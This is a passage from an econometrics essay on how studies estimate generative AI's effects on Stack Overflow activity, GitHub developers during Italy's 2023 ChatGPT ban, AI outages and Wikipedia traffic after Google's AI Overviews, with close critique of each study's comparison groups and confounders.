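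Lodefalk and colleagues applied the method to their job ads. The average gap after ChatGPT was −0.169, and the breakdown value was 0.25, meaning that drift only a quarter the size of the largest movement before the event would make the result compatible with no effect. This gap is measured from February 2020, so it includes the part that opened between April and November 2022. The further decline that the two-date equation attributes to ChatGPT is much smaller and would be even easier to overturn.

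The breakdown value is low partly because the test is severe for these data: drift can build up every month, and the period after the release lasts more than three years. The comparison period starts in January 2020, so the largest earlier movement probably comes from the first lockdowns. A study that began in 2021 might report a much higher breakdown value for the same decline because its earlier months were calmer. The value is meaningful only to the extent that the earlier period is a fair guide to later shocks.

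No one has run this test on the Swedish employment result, although Lodefalk and colleagues plan to. As a rough illustration, if the largest half-yearly movement before 2022 was 1 point, M = 1 would allow the groups to drift up to 6 points apart over the six half-years to early 2025. That drift could account for the entire 5.5 per cent fall, even before allowing for sampling error. The test would be harder to pass with the US payroll data, because the gap for young workers moved by about 13 points during the pandemic boom.

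## Question-and-answer sites and publishers: comparing one platform with another

Researchers can also build a comparison group from websites, by comparing a site whose users can easily turn to AI with similar sites where AI helps less or is harder to reach. They usually measure the number of posts, so they don't need exposure scores or occupation codes. The weakness is that these studies cover few sites, whereas a payroll study can compare hundreds of occupations. With only one affected site, the estimate also includes the effects of everything else that happened to that site after the AI tool launched.

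Most of this research is about Stack Overflow, where programmers post questions and others answer them and vote on the answers. ChatGPT could answer many of these questions within seconds and in private, so each question programmers asked it instead was one fewer on the public site.

### Stack Overflow against four other sites

To measure the loss, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared the weekly number of questions and answers on Stack Overflow with the number on four other sites:

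- the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow;
- Segmentfault, a Chinese site for programmers;
- Mathematics, a forum for university-level questions;
- Math Overflow, a forum for research-level questions.

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, although people there can reach it through a VPN. The two mathematics forums serve as comparisons because the free version of ChatGPT was poor at mathematics at the time, scoring in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams.

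The regression has the same form as in the labour studies, with a fixed effect for each site and each week. The data cover 48 weeks before the release of ChatGPT and 25 weeks after it, to the end of May 2023. The coefficient is −0.163, a fall of 15 per cent relative to the other sites, and the published standard error implies a range of about 5 to 24 per cent. Weekly estimates show little change for the first eight weeks after the release, then a steady fall that levelled off at around 25 per cent by the end of April 2023.

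The widely quoted figure of 16 per cent comes from the preprint *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023), which used data from January 2019 onwards and let each site follow its own straight-line trend. The published version starts in 2022 to leave out the pandemic surge in posting. It is reassuring that such different periods give almost the same answer.

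Votes in the first five weeks after posting hardly changed, although the share of badly rated posts should have fallen if ChatGPT had replaced only poor questions. The decline was smallest among first-time users, whose posts fell by 8 per cent relative to the comparison sites, against about 22 per cent for users with between 1 and 100 earlier posts and 15 per cent for those with more than 100.

Comparing programming languages gives a more specific test. ChatGPT should help most with languages that were common in its training data, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found larger falls for languages with more projects on the code-hosting site GitHub (a correlation of −0.45 across 69 languages and related technologies). Python and JavaScript had some of the largest falls, while questions about CUDA, Nvidia's tool for running AI and other heavy computation on graphics cards, rose slightly. A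 general slump in programming would not obviously produce this pattern.

Part of the correlation may be an artefact of the scale, however. The researchers divided each language's weekly posts by their standard deviation, and small languages have noisier counts. If the usual weekly variation is 10 per cent of the average for a large language and 22 per cent for a small one, a 20 per cent fall in posts is 2 standard deviations for the large language but 0.9 for the small one. A separate difference-in-differences comparison of popular and less popular languages found the same pattern, so the scale is unlikely to explain all of the correlation.

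Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their estimate of a 25 per cent relative fall in Stack Overflow posts a lower bound, mainly because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too. The raw figures fit this. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by about a third within six months, from 60,000 to 40,000, so the 25 per cent relative fall implies that the other sites lost roughly 11 per cent on average (0.67 ÷ 0.75 = 0.89). Any AI-written posts on Stack Overflow would also hide part of the fall in human-written ones.

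But 25 per cent is a lower bound only if no other shock hurt Stack Overflow more than the comparison sites. A slump in Western technology firms, for example, would reduce programmers' questions without affecting mathematicians, and Russian and Chinese programmers work in economies with their own business cycles. Comparing Stack Overflow with these four sites would therefore not remove the effect of the slump from the estimate.

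### The war in Ukraine and China's reopening

Two of the comparison sites serve countries that went through large shocks of their own. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, about eight weeks into the data. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, China abruptly dropped most of its COVID controls, and a wave of infections followed.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the start of the invasion is visible in the weekly figures, and they report that their results hold without the Russian and Chinese sites. They do not discuss China's reopening. But the design limits how much either event could matter, because the four comparison sites count equally and a shock to one of them moves the estimate, which is in logarithms, by only a quarter of the shock's size. Two invented examples show the possible bias. If the war had permanently cut posts on the Russian site by 20 per cent, most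 of the "before" period would already include the loss, and the estimate would move by less than 1 percentage point. In the worst case, a 20 per cent loss would last until exactly the week of ChatGPT's release and then vanish. The recovery would make Stack Overflow look worse by comparison, and the true effect would be about 11 per cent instead of the estimated 15.

China's reopening could have delayed the apparent start of ChatGPT's effect. If illness had cut posts on the Chinese site by 30 per cent in December and January, a true relative fall of 10 per cent on Stack Overflow would have looked like about 2 per cent in those weeks. The measured fall would then have grown as Chinese programmers returned to work. The steady decline in the weekly estimates does begin in late January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release and just after the Chinese New Year. But growth on the Chinese site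 cannot explain the size of the fall, because posts there would have had to more than triple for that growth alone to produce a relative loss of 25 per cent.

The estimates by user experience suggest that Segmentfault, the Chinese site, lost posts. They exclude Segmentfault because the researchers had no experience data for it. The coefficients for the four experience groups, weighted by each group's share of posts, average about −0.20, against −0.163 when all four comparison sites are included. This calculation is rough because the mix of users differs between sites. If it is right, whatever happened in China, including any use of ChatGPT there, made the published effect too small.

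### Telling acceleration from continuation

Stack Overflow was shrinking long before ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives yearly totals from the public database of the Stack Exchange network, to which the site belongs:

| Year | New questions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | the peak year |
| 2019 | 1,755,877 | −7% a year since 2016 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | +6% |
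| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −15% a year since 2020 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

Activity on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT's release, so a simple before-and-after count attributes part of that existing decline to ChatGPT. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports 22 per cent fewer answers after the release and attributes the drop to ChatGPT, but part of it would have happened anyway.

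A first correction is to extend the earlier trend. If questions had kept falling by 15 per cent a year, there would have been about 1.13 million in 2023, and the actual number was 30 per cent lower. Using the slower decline of 2016 to 2019, the shortfall would be 37 per cent. The 15 per cent rate is measured from 2020, an unusually busy pandemic year, so it probably overstates the underlying decline and understates the shortfall.

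A second method compares the site with itself a year earlier, which also removes seasonal patterns such as quiet Christmas weeks. In an invented example, a site has 100 questions in the six months before 30 November 2021 and 92 in the six months after. Around the same date in 2022, it has 85 before and 64 after, a fall of 25 per cent. At the previous year's rate of decline, it would have had 78 questions after that date (85 × 0.92), so only the difference between 78 and 64, about 18 per cent, is acceleration.

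*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) applies this design to about six million posts from May 2021 to May 2023. The number of questions and answers fell faster after ChatGPT's release than in the year before. Views and scores per question also fell, but their decline did not visibly speed up.

That second result is hard to interpret because views and scores accumulate. The data appear to contain running totals up to early 2024, so a question from May 2022 had about a year longer to collect views than one from May 2023. Newer questions would therefore have lower totals even if readers' interest stayed constant. Counting only the votes each post receives in its first five weeks, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

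A comparison with the previous year also assumes that nothing else sped up the decline. The year before ChatGPT overlapped with the last months of the technology boom, while the months after its release were a time of layoffs and high interest rates. If unemployed programmers ask fewer work questions, the estimated effect of ChatGPT includes that loss.

### Reddit programming communities

Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities by topic, provides evidence against a general slump in activity among programmers. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compared daily questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics from October 2022 to mid-March 2023 with those in the same months a year earlier, then repeated the analysis for Reddit communities on the same topics. Questions on Stack Overflow fell markedly, by about 20 per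 cent within 15 weeks according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, but posts on Reddit showed no detectable decline.

If layoffs or expensive credit had reduced programmers' need for help, Reddit should have lost posts as well. Burtch and colleagues attribute the difference to social ties. People come to Reddit's programming communities partly for company, which a chatbot replaces less well than it replaces a quick technical answer. Some users may also have moved from Stack Overflow to Reddit, which would hide a loss on Reddit.

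Burtch and colleagues also measured visits, using daily figures from the analytics firm SimilarWeb for the 1,000 most popular websites. They built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other sites whose combined traffic had closely followed Stack Overflow's before ChatGPT's release. After the release, Stack Overflow had about 1 million (12 per cent) fewer visitors a day than the mix predicted. The data start in September 2022, so the researchers could fit the weights to only three months of traffic, which didn't include a Christmas holiday. Some sites in the mix may also have lost visitors to ChatGPT, which would make the estimate too small.

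The studies differ on who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts posting questions became older on average, which suggests that newcomers were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the smallest loss among first-time users. Burtch's team measured experience by account age, while del Rio-Chanona's team used the number of earlier posts. Only del Rio-Chanona's team compared newcomers with newcomers on other sites.

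*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, published in *Information Systems Research*, supports the first finding, reporting stronger effects among inexperienced users. It also reports that questions fell by 14 per cent on average and by 28 per cent by May 2023, and that simpler questions were the most likely to disappear. *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer*, which also uses difference-in-differences, puts the average fall at only 2.6 per cent. Differences in how long after the release each study covers can produce gaps this large, since the weekly estimates against the four other sites barely moved for two months.

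### The ban, the strike and the protests

On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned answers written with it. According to *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026), the moderators said that such answers read well, were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. Weekly or monthly data cannot separate two events five days apart, so every estimate above includes the effects of both.

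The ban on AI-written answers is part of ChatGPT's total effect on the site, because there would have been no ban without ChatGPT. But the ban is a confounder for an estimate of how many programmers turned to a chatbot instead of asking strangers, because moderators also lower the number of posts when they delete AI-written answers.

The ban should affect questions less than answers, since few people need a chatbot to write a question. In the comparison with four other sites, questions fell by 10 per cent, and the range for that estimate just includes zero. Answers must therefore have fallen by more, roughly a fifth. The ban may explain part of the difference, but experienced users may also have answered less because fewer people were there to read their answers.

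*Unraveling the Impact*, also in *Information Systems Research*, treats the ban itself as the event and uses AskProgramming, a Reddit community, as the comparison group. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive in tone, and received more upvotes, compared with answers on AskProgramming. Users posted fewer questions and answers, and the number of first-time contributors seems to have fallen. The proposed explanation is that people who answer questions work harder to show their own knowledge when a site forbids AI.

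The comparison would isolate the ban's effect only if ChatGPT had otherwise affected both sites equally, but Burtch and colleagues found a large loss on Stack Overflow and none on Reddit. If the easy questions went to ChatGPT, those that remained on Stack Overflow would need longer answers even without a ban. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* attributes the lengthening to this shift. It reports that questions grew from about 39 to 43.5 lines and answers from 20.5 to 22 lines in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The two papers attribute much the same change to different causes. Reddit users were also still free to post AI-written answers, which could have changed the tone and length of answers in the comparison group.

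The ban study includes two checks meant to rule this out. The first repeats the analysis with Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. The second is a survey that asked 440 people how a ban on a forum would change their answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the study's online appendix reports average changes of +0.62 for effort, +0.38 for friendliness and +0.11 for depth of knowledge. The survey responses support the proposed motive, but they describe imagined behaviour, and the change in depth is small.

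Events in mid-2023 make longer comparisons harder still. In May, Stack Exchange told its moderators to stop relying on software that detects AI-written text, and from June to August many moderators went on strike over the network's policy on AI content. In June, many Reddit communities closed temporarily in protest at new charges for access to the site's data. A comparison of Stack Overflow with Reddit across that summer would also pick up any difference between the effects of the strike and the protests. If the strike had cut posts on Stack Overflow by 5 per cent and the protests had cut Reddit's by 10 per cent, the estimate would understate the loss to AI by about 5 percentage points. Burtch and colleagues' data end in March 2023, and the data in the comparison with four other sites end in May, so neither includes the strike or the protests.

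### Stack Overflow in 2026

The decline since then has been almost total. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) counts 969 new questions in September 2026, against 109,120 in November 2022. For June 2026, PPC Land gives 1,076 questions and KIberblick, which used the same public database at a later date, gives 1,705. Deletions cannot explain the difference, because they would make the later count lower. Both counts are below 2 per cent of the level before ChatGPT.

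The true fall over the longer comparison is probably even steeper, because the database omits deleted questions and older months have had more time to lose them. The company disputes that the site is dying. Its head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. The number of new questions does not measure how many people still read the old answers.

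Extending the earlier decline of 15 per cent a year would have left about 817,000 questions in 2025, seven times the actual number, so the old trend explains only a small part of the fall. Dividing the rest between AI and other causes is much harder. Poleg (2026), in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, counts the strike and later changes to the rules on AI content as separate breaks in the series and concludes that AI alone cannot account for the fall since 2022. PPC Land, by contrast, presents Stack Overflow as an unusually clean measure of people switching to chatbots, because publishers' traffic also depends on search rankings, paywalls and social media. Stack Overflow does avoid those confounders, but the ban and the strike also affected its figures.

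Such a decline also reinforces itself, because people have less reason to ask when fewer experts answer, and experts have less reason to answer when there are fewer readers. AI could therefore have started the collapse even if some of the lost questions never went to a chatbot.

The comparison sites can no longer be used to measure AI's effect on Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend their estimate beyond May 2023 because models had since become available in Russia and China and had improved greatly at mathematics. Once the comparison sites also lose posts to AI, the gap between them and Stack Overflow can stop growing or shrink while AI's effect keeps growing.

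### Sites that choose their own rules on AI

In the weeks after Stack Overflow's ban, moderators of many other Stack Exchange forums announced similar rules, so forums that banned AI content can be compared with forums that did not. Wang and Zheng (2024) used a synthetic control to make this comparison in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* They report that the volume and quality of both questions and answers fell after a ban, and that fewer questions were resolved. In their account, human answers of even lower average quality partly replaced the banned ones, and the shortage of good answers then discouraged people from asking.

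However, the forums chose whether to ban AI-written answers, and their reasons can bias the result. Moderators are most likely to impose a ban where many such answers are being posted, and those may be the forums whose subjects ChatGPT handles best. These forums would lose questions to ChatGPT with or without a ban, and the loss would appear in the comparison as an effect of the ban. A synthetic control helps by matching forums on their past activity, but a forum's activity in 2021 is a poor predictor of how well ChatGPT would answer its questions.

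Liu's study of 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites, excluding Stack Overflow, suggests that AI arrived unevenly. Liu tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure". From the second quarter of 2023, these words appeared about 14 per cent more often than expected from the earlier trend. The largest rise among 1,000 lists of ordinary words of similar frequency was 7 per cent.

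The rise depended strongly on how much people edited their answers before ChatGPT existed. The words rose by about 29 per cent relative to the ordinary words on the least edited third of sites, and did not rise on the most edited third. Liu has no record of which sites adopted a ban or when, and cannot tell whether authors on the heavily edited sites used AI less or rewrote what it produced. If careful communities were also quicker to adopt bans, a comparison of sites with and without bans would partly measure how careful the communities were.

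AI-written posts on comparison sites can also weaken the lower-bound argument, which assumes that ChatGPT only reduces posting. If users of a comparison site post AI-written answers that they would not otherwise have written, the site's post count rises and Stack Overflow's relative loss looks too large. This bias was probably small for the two mathematics forums in early 2023, when ChatGPT was still poor at mathematics.

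Managers of an art marketplace may likewise begin to accept AI-made images because sales are falling, or because sellers are already uploading them without saying so. In either case, human artists may have begun to leave before the change. If departing artists move to a rival marketplace that still refuses AI images, comparing the two would count each of them twice, once as a loss and once as the rival's gain. Tracking individual artists across both marketplaces would avoid the double counting.

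News publishers face a corresponding decision about whether to block AI crawlers, the programs that copy web pages to train language models or help them answer questions. Falling traffic gives publishers reason to look for a response. The advertising company Teads, for example, told investors that page views across its publishers had fallen by 10 to 15 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, PPC Land reports. Comparing publishers that block crawlers with those that do not could show whether blocking protects readership or reduces it, for instance because chatbots stop linking to the site.

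If the publishers that lose readers fastest are the first to block crawlers, comparing them with publishers that don't block will make blocking look harmful even when it has no effect. Large publishers may instead block to negotiate payment for their articles, and they differ from small ones in how much they depend on search engines. A better comparison group would be publishers that blocked crawlers a year later, since they eventually made the same choice. An event study could then show whether the early group was losing readers before it blocked crawlers. It could not separate the effect of blocking from that of a paywall introduced in the same month.

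Results also depend on how traffic is measured. If an analytics service counts visits by crawlers, a publisher that blocks crawlers will show a fall in traffic even if it has lost no readers. On Wikipedia, total visits rose over a year in which human traffic fell by 8 per cent.

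## Bans, outages and staggered launches as natural experiments

ChatGPT became available in most of the world on the same day, so a study built around that day also captures the effects of other changes in late 2022. A *natural experiment*, in which an outside event changes access to AI for some people but not others, avoids much of this problem.

Italy's temporary loss of ChatGPT in 2023 is a natural experiment. On 31 March, the country's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after answering the authority's objections. The European Central Bank was raising interest rates that spring, but for Italy, France and Portugal alike. A confounder would have to be specific to Italy and begin in the same week as the ban. The return of access provides a second test, because any loss caused by the ban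 should fade once people can use ChatGPT again.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub developers who listed their location as Italy, France or Portugal. The data cover public projects from 4 February to 26 May 2023, which includes the eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. They matched Italian developers with French and Portuguese ones who had similar profiles, earlier activity and programming languages, then estimated a difference-in-differences regression with separate terms for the ban and the weeks after it.

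The table shows how much three outcomes changed among Italian developers from the weeks before the ban, relative to the comparison group. Code output is the number of projects started, changes saved and changes proposed to other people's projects. Knowledge sharing is the number of code reviews, problem reports and discussions. Skill acquisition is the number of programming languages a developer used for the first time.

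| Outcome | During the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Code output | −6.4% | −0.7% (not significant) |
| Knowledge sharing | −2.8% (not significant) | +9.6% |
| Skill acquisition | −8.4% (weakly significant) | +1.3% (not significant) |

Code output fell when access to ChatGPT ended and recovered when access returned, as expected if ChatGPT affected output. The published standard error implies a fall of between 2 and 10 per cent. Among novices, the quarter of users with the newest accounts, output fell by 15.2 per cent and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban. Output did not fall significantly among more experienced developers.

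The result for knowledge sharing is harder to interpret. Bonabi and colleagues present the 9.6 per cent as a benefit of access to ChatGPT, and suggest that developers used the time it saved them to help others. But Italian developers also had ChatGPT in the eight weeks before the ban, so access alone can't explain why they shared more afterwards.

Public holidays may explain part of the estimated rise after the ban. The only significant weekly rise, 21 per cent, was in the week of 13 to 19 May, which included Ascension Day, a Thursday holiday in France but not in Italy or Portugal. Many French employees also take the Friday off. Bonabi and colleagues control for the number of working days, but an official calendar doesn't count that Friday as a holiday.

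The same problem affects code output. It fell by 7.9 per cent in the first week of the ban and by 7.4 per cent in the fourth, though the fourth-week fall was less statistically significant. The fourth week included 25 April, a holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. The holiday was on a Tuesday, so Italians could take the Monday off for a four-day weekend. The first week had no Italian public holiday, so the fall in that week is better evidence of the ban's effect.

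The study covers tens of thousands of developers but only three countries, and only one of those had a ban. Anything else that happened in Italy that month affected all Italian developers together. The standard errors allow for differences between developers but not for national events, so the published ranges understate the true uncertainty.

### A second study of the same ban

In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They recorded whether each user produced any output on each working day, and compared 27 to 30 March, before Italy's ChatGPT ban, with 3 to 6 April, after it began. For all users together, the ban had no significant effect on the likelihood of producing output on a given day. The estimate is a rise of 0.6 percentage points from a base of 23 per cent,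 with a margin of error from a relative fall of about 4 per cent to a relative rise of about 9 per cent.

Among less experienced users (those with accounts created in 2017 or later), the chance of producing output on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points, or about 8 per cent. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that ChatGPT may have slowed these developers down, because its code contained errors that they couldn't easily spot. Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for the novices in their study.

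The two studies measured different things. If a developer who saves four changes a day with ChatGPT saves three without it, a count falls by a quarter, but a yes-or-no record of activity doesn't change. The groups also differ, with less experienced users making up half of one sample and novices a quarter of the other. As Bonabi and colleagues point out, Kreitmeir and Raschky's window is very short for software work, where a task can take weeks.

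One of Kreitmeir and Raschky's results seems too large to be an effect of the ban. Among less experienced users, their measure of how many proposed changes project owners accepted rose by 1.2 points from a base of 2.6, an increase of almost half within four days. ChatGPT was four months old, and it is hard to believe that using it had reduced their accepted work by that much. The result held after a correction for testing many outcomes, and two placebo tests, one in the preceding week and one in the week before Easter 2022, showed nothing similar. The rise could still reflect an unrelated difference between Italy and its neighbours that week.

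The researchers had earlier reached a very different conclusion. In the first version, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days. The outcome behind that figure was the release of a finished version of a program, which happened on only 2.4 per cent of user-days, and the fall was 1.2 points. It applied to users who listed an employer or other organisation. The paper's main table gives eight estimates for those two days (four outcomes for two groups of users), and this is the only significant one. If eight independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about a third:

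1 − 0.95^8 = 0.34

The 2024 paper replaces the earlier one, so the 50 per cent figure is no longer the researchers' own estimate.

### VPNs and other ways round the ban

Some Italians kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that on the first working day of the ban, an index of Google searches for VPNs rose 52 points more in Italy than predicted from other EU countries. The average rise over the week was about 21 points. The number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, was about 9 per cent higher than expected.

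The studies count Italians who evaded the ban as having lost ChatGPT, so they understate the effect of actually losing it. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out a serious bias by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people had a VPN. This assumption seems wrong, because search interest in VPNs peaked on the first Monday.

Users may also have switched from ChatGPT to other AI tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky report that the chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues report that neither had yet launched in Europe. GitHub Copilot was certainly available. To check whether developers switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in languages that Copilot fully supports with projects in other languages. Code output fell by 5.2 per cent in the fully supported languages and 8.5 per cent in the others. Switching to Copilot could explain the smaller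 fall, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

A rough calculation helps to judge whether a loss of 6.4 per cent is plausible. Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which programmers with Copilot completed about 26 per cent more tasks. Losing a gain of that size would mean a fall of 21 per cent (1 ÷ 1.26 = 0.79). For the average developer's output to fall by 6.4 per cent, the share who depended on ChatGPT and found no replacement would have to be:

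6.4 ÷ 21 = 0.30

Three in ten is a lot for a four-month-old tool. The low end of the estimate, a 2 per cent fall, would require only about one in ten.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9 per cent worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. Lost work can't explain a gap that large, because losing 6.4 per cent of output for four weeks reduces a year's output by only about half a per cent. Investors didn't know that the ban would last four weeks, and may have expected a longer one or similar bans elsewhere. The estimate therefore measures expectations about AI as well as its current use.

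### Outages

AI services also fail without warning, usually for a few hours. Outages are weaker evidence than bans in one respect, because they affect users everywhere, but they are frequent enough that a researcher can average over hundreds of them. An interest-rate rise or a holiday is unlikely to coincide with most of those outages.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, compared stock trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. They concluded that a significant number of investors use ChatGPT in ways that influence their trades.

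The largest collection of outages is *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers in 2025 and 2026. Wu combined it with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain on which anyone can run small programs. Some traders write Ethereum bots that profit from price gaps and from the order in which the network processes transactions. The blockchain records both when a trader releases a new bot and when an existing bot trades, so Wu could separate writing software from running it.

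The model predicts the number of traders who release a new bot on a given day:

expected number = exp(constant + β₀H₀ + β₁H₁ + β₂H₂ + β₃H₃ + weekday effect + month effect)

H₀ is the number of hours of AI outage on that day, and H₁ to H₃ are the hours on each of the three days before. An eight-hour outage multiplies the expected number of same-day releases by exp(8 × β₀). Wu estimates this ratio at 0.67, a fall of a third, or about 5 per cent per hour of outage (β₀ = −0.05). The ratio is 0.66 two days after the outage, and releases rebound on the third day. Wu's explanation is that a bot takes several days to write, test and release, so an interruption at the writing stage reduces releases days later.

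Bots that were already running traded as usual. The same traders' releases of programs unrelated to trading didn't fall either. That is a useful placebo test, because a failure at a shared cloud company could have disrupted the traders' other tools along with the AI service. The size of the effect is still surprising, since a programmer whose usual service fails can often switch to another provider.

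### Losing a tool for a month and working with it for years

The rebound after three days suggests that at least part of the effect was postponed work. People who expect a tool to return soon can put off tasks that need it, so the immediate loss looks larger than the effect of having no AI at all. A developer who has organised a project around ChatGPT may also work more slowly for a few weeks after losing it than someone who never used it.

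Outage studies can also understate AI's effect. Wu cites research on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. An outage study of those agents would find almost no effect from the assistant, although it had made them faster.

Bans and outages are too short to show how employers adapt. A company that can do the same work with fewer junior programmers may stop replacing those who leave, as the payroll studies suggest, but it won't start hiring again because a chatbot is unavailable for a month. Italy's ban also came when the tools were much weaker and firms had barely begun to use them. The ban's effects therefore show how much some developers relied on ChatGPT in April 2023, but they can't be compared with the shortfall in young workers' jobs by 2026.

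### AI Overviews and Wikipedia

A staggered launch can cover a longer period. Google made AI Overviews, its AI-written answers to searches, a standard feature in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this delay to estimate how many visits Wikipedia lost because of AI Overviews.

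Wikipedia publishes how many people reach each article from a search engine each month, but not which country they are in, so the researchers used language as a substitute for location. About 40 per cent of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, while about 77 per cent of the German edition's comes from Germany and about 77 per cent of the French edition's comes from France. They compared each English article with the article on the same subject in German (499,927 pairs) or French (530,873 pairs), from December 2023 to December 2024.

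Matching articles by subject removes much of the noise because, for example, if a film revives interest in a historical figure, readers will look the person up in both languages. The regression includes fixed effects for each article in each language and for each month, and it gives popular articles more weight so that it estimates the change in total traffic.

Search visits to English articles fell by 5.45 per cent relative to German and 4.82 per cent relative to French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that this amounts to about 100 million lost visits a month. They also compared 315,054 English articles with Japanese ones, ending the comparison in July 2024 because Google launched AI Overviews in Japan in August. English traffic fell by 16.53 per cent relative to Japanese.

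Readers can reproduce all three estimates by hand from the published averages. In the German sample, for example, average monthly search visits per English article fell from 4,222 before the launch to 3,559 after it, or 0.843 of the earlier level. Visits per German article fell to 0.892 of their earlier level. Dividing 0.843 by 0.892 gives 0.945, a 5.5 per cent fall for the English articles relative to the German ones.

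| Comparison edition | Change in English | Change in comparison edition | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, to December 2024 | −15.7% | −10.8% | −5.45% |
| French, to December 2024 | −15.8% | −11.5% | −4.82% |
| Japanese, to July 2024 | −15.2% | +1.5% | −16.53% |

English traffic fell by about 15 per cent in every sample. German and French traffic fell by about two-thirds as much, although AI Overviews weren't yet available in those languages. In a before-and-after comparison of English traffic alone, the whole fall would have looked like an effect of AI Overviews.

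An older estimate from Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's Wikipedia study, a fall of about 15 per cent, is still in circulation. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, published in May 2026, cites it, but the effect is only about a third as large in the study's October 2026 version.

The 5 per cent fall is an average that includes many readers who never saw an AI Overview. If the whole fall came from American readers, their search visits would have dropped by about 13 per cent (5.1 ÷ 0.40). That is probably too high, because Google extended the feature to other countries from August 2024 and some readers there also use the English edition. The estimate also leaves out the other Wikipedia articles that lost visitors would have clicked on.

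### Whether other language editions are a fair comparison

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested the parallel trends assumption. A placebo test with a false launch date of March 2024, using only data from before May, showed no significant effect. A straight-line trend fitted to the five months before the launch wasn't significant either, but the month-by-month event study showed some differences between the editions in that period.

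These differences matter most for French. English traffic was growing relative to French before May 2024. If that trend would have continued without AI Overviews, the estimated fall they caused is about 11 per cent instead of 5, but five months of data cannot reliably predict the next eight. The same adjustment leaves the German estimate at about 5 per cent.

The researchers also applied Rambachan and Roth's sensitivity test. For German, the result remains significant if the gap between the editions drifts each month by up to 40 per cent of its largest monthly movement before the launch. For French, the limit is 35 per cent. They call this considerable robustness because the drift can build up over eight months. The result would no longer be significant with drift of 100 per cent, the usual benchmark.

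None of these checks fully accounts for seasonal changes in traffic. The data cover December to April before the launch and May to December after it, so they include no earlier summer. American schools close in late May or June, most German and French ones in late June or July, and Japanese ones in late July. If pupils and students account for much of Wikipedia's search traffic, visits to English Wikipedia should drop earlier than visits to the other editions every year, starting at about the time of year AI Overviews launched. This could also help explain the large Japanese estimate, because that comparison covers only May to July, when Japanese schools are mostly in session.

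The English series generally stayed below the German and French ones through December, long after schools had reopened, so the school calendar can't explain the whole gap. Repeating the analysis on the same months a year earlier, when nobody had AI Overviews by default, would show how much of the gap is seasonal.

Other events in 2024 could also have affected traffic to each edition differently. Germany hosted the European football championship in June and July, and Paris hosted the Olympic Games in July and August, which probably raised German and French traffic. The US presidential election in November would have raised English traffic. In the same week that AI Overviews launched in the US, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a stronger model that free users of ChatGPT could try. GPT-4o was also available in Germany and France, so the comparison removes its effect unless Americans adopted it faster.

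Splitting the estimate by subject would help with most of these problems, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan report only the overall effect. Google shows AI Overviews much more often for some kinds of search than for others. If English traffic fell mainly on subjects where the feature often appears, school holidays would be a less likely explanation.

### Telling people from bots

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use counts meant to include only human visitors. Page views are often less reliable because many automated programs read web pages and some disguise themselves as people.

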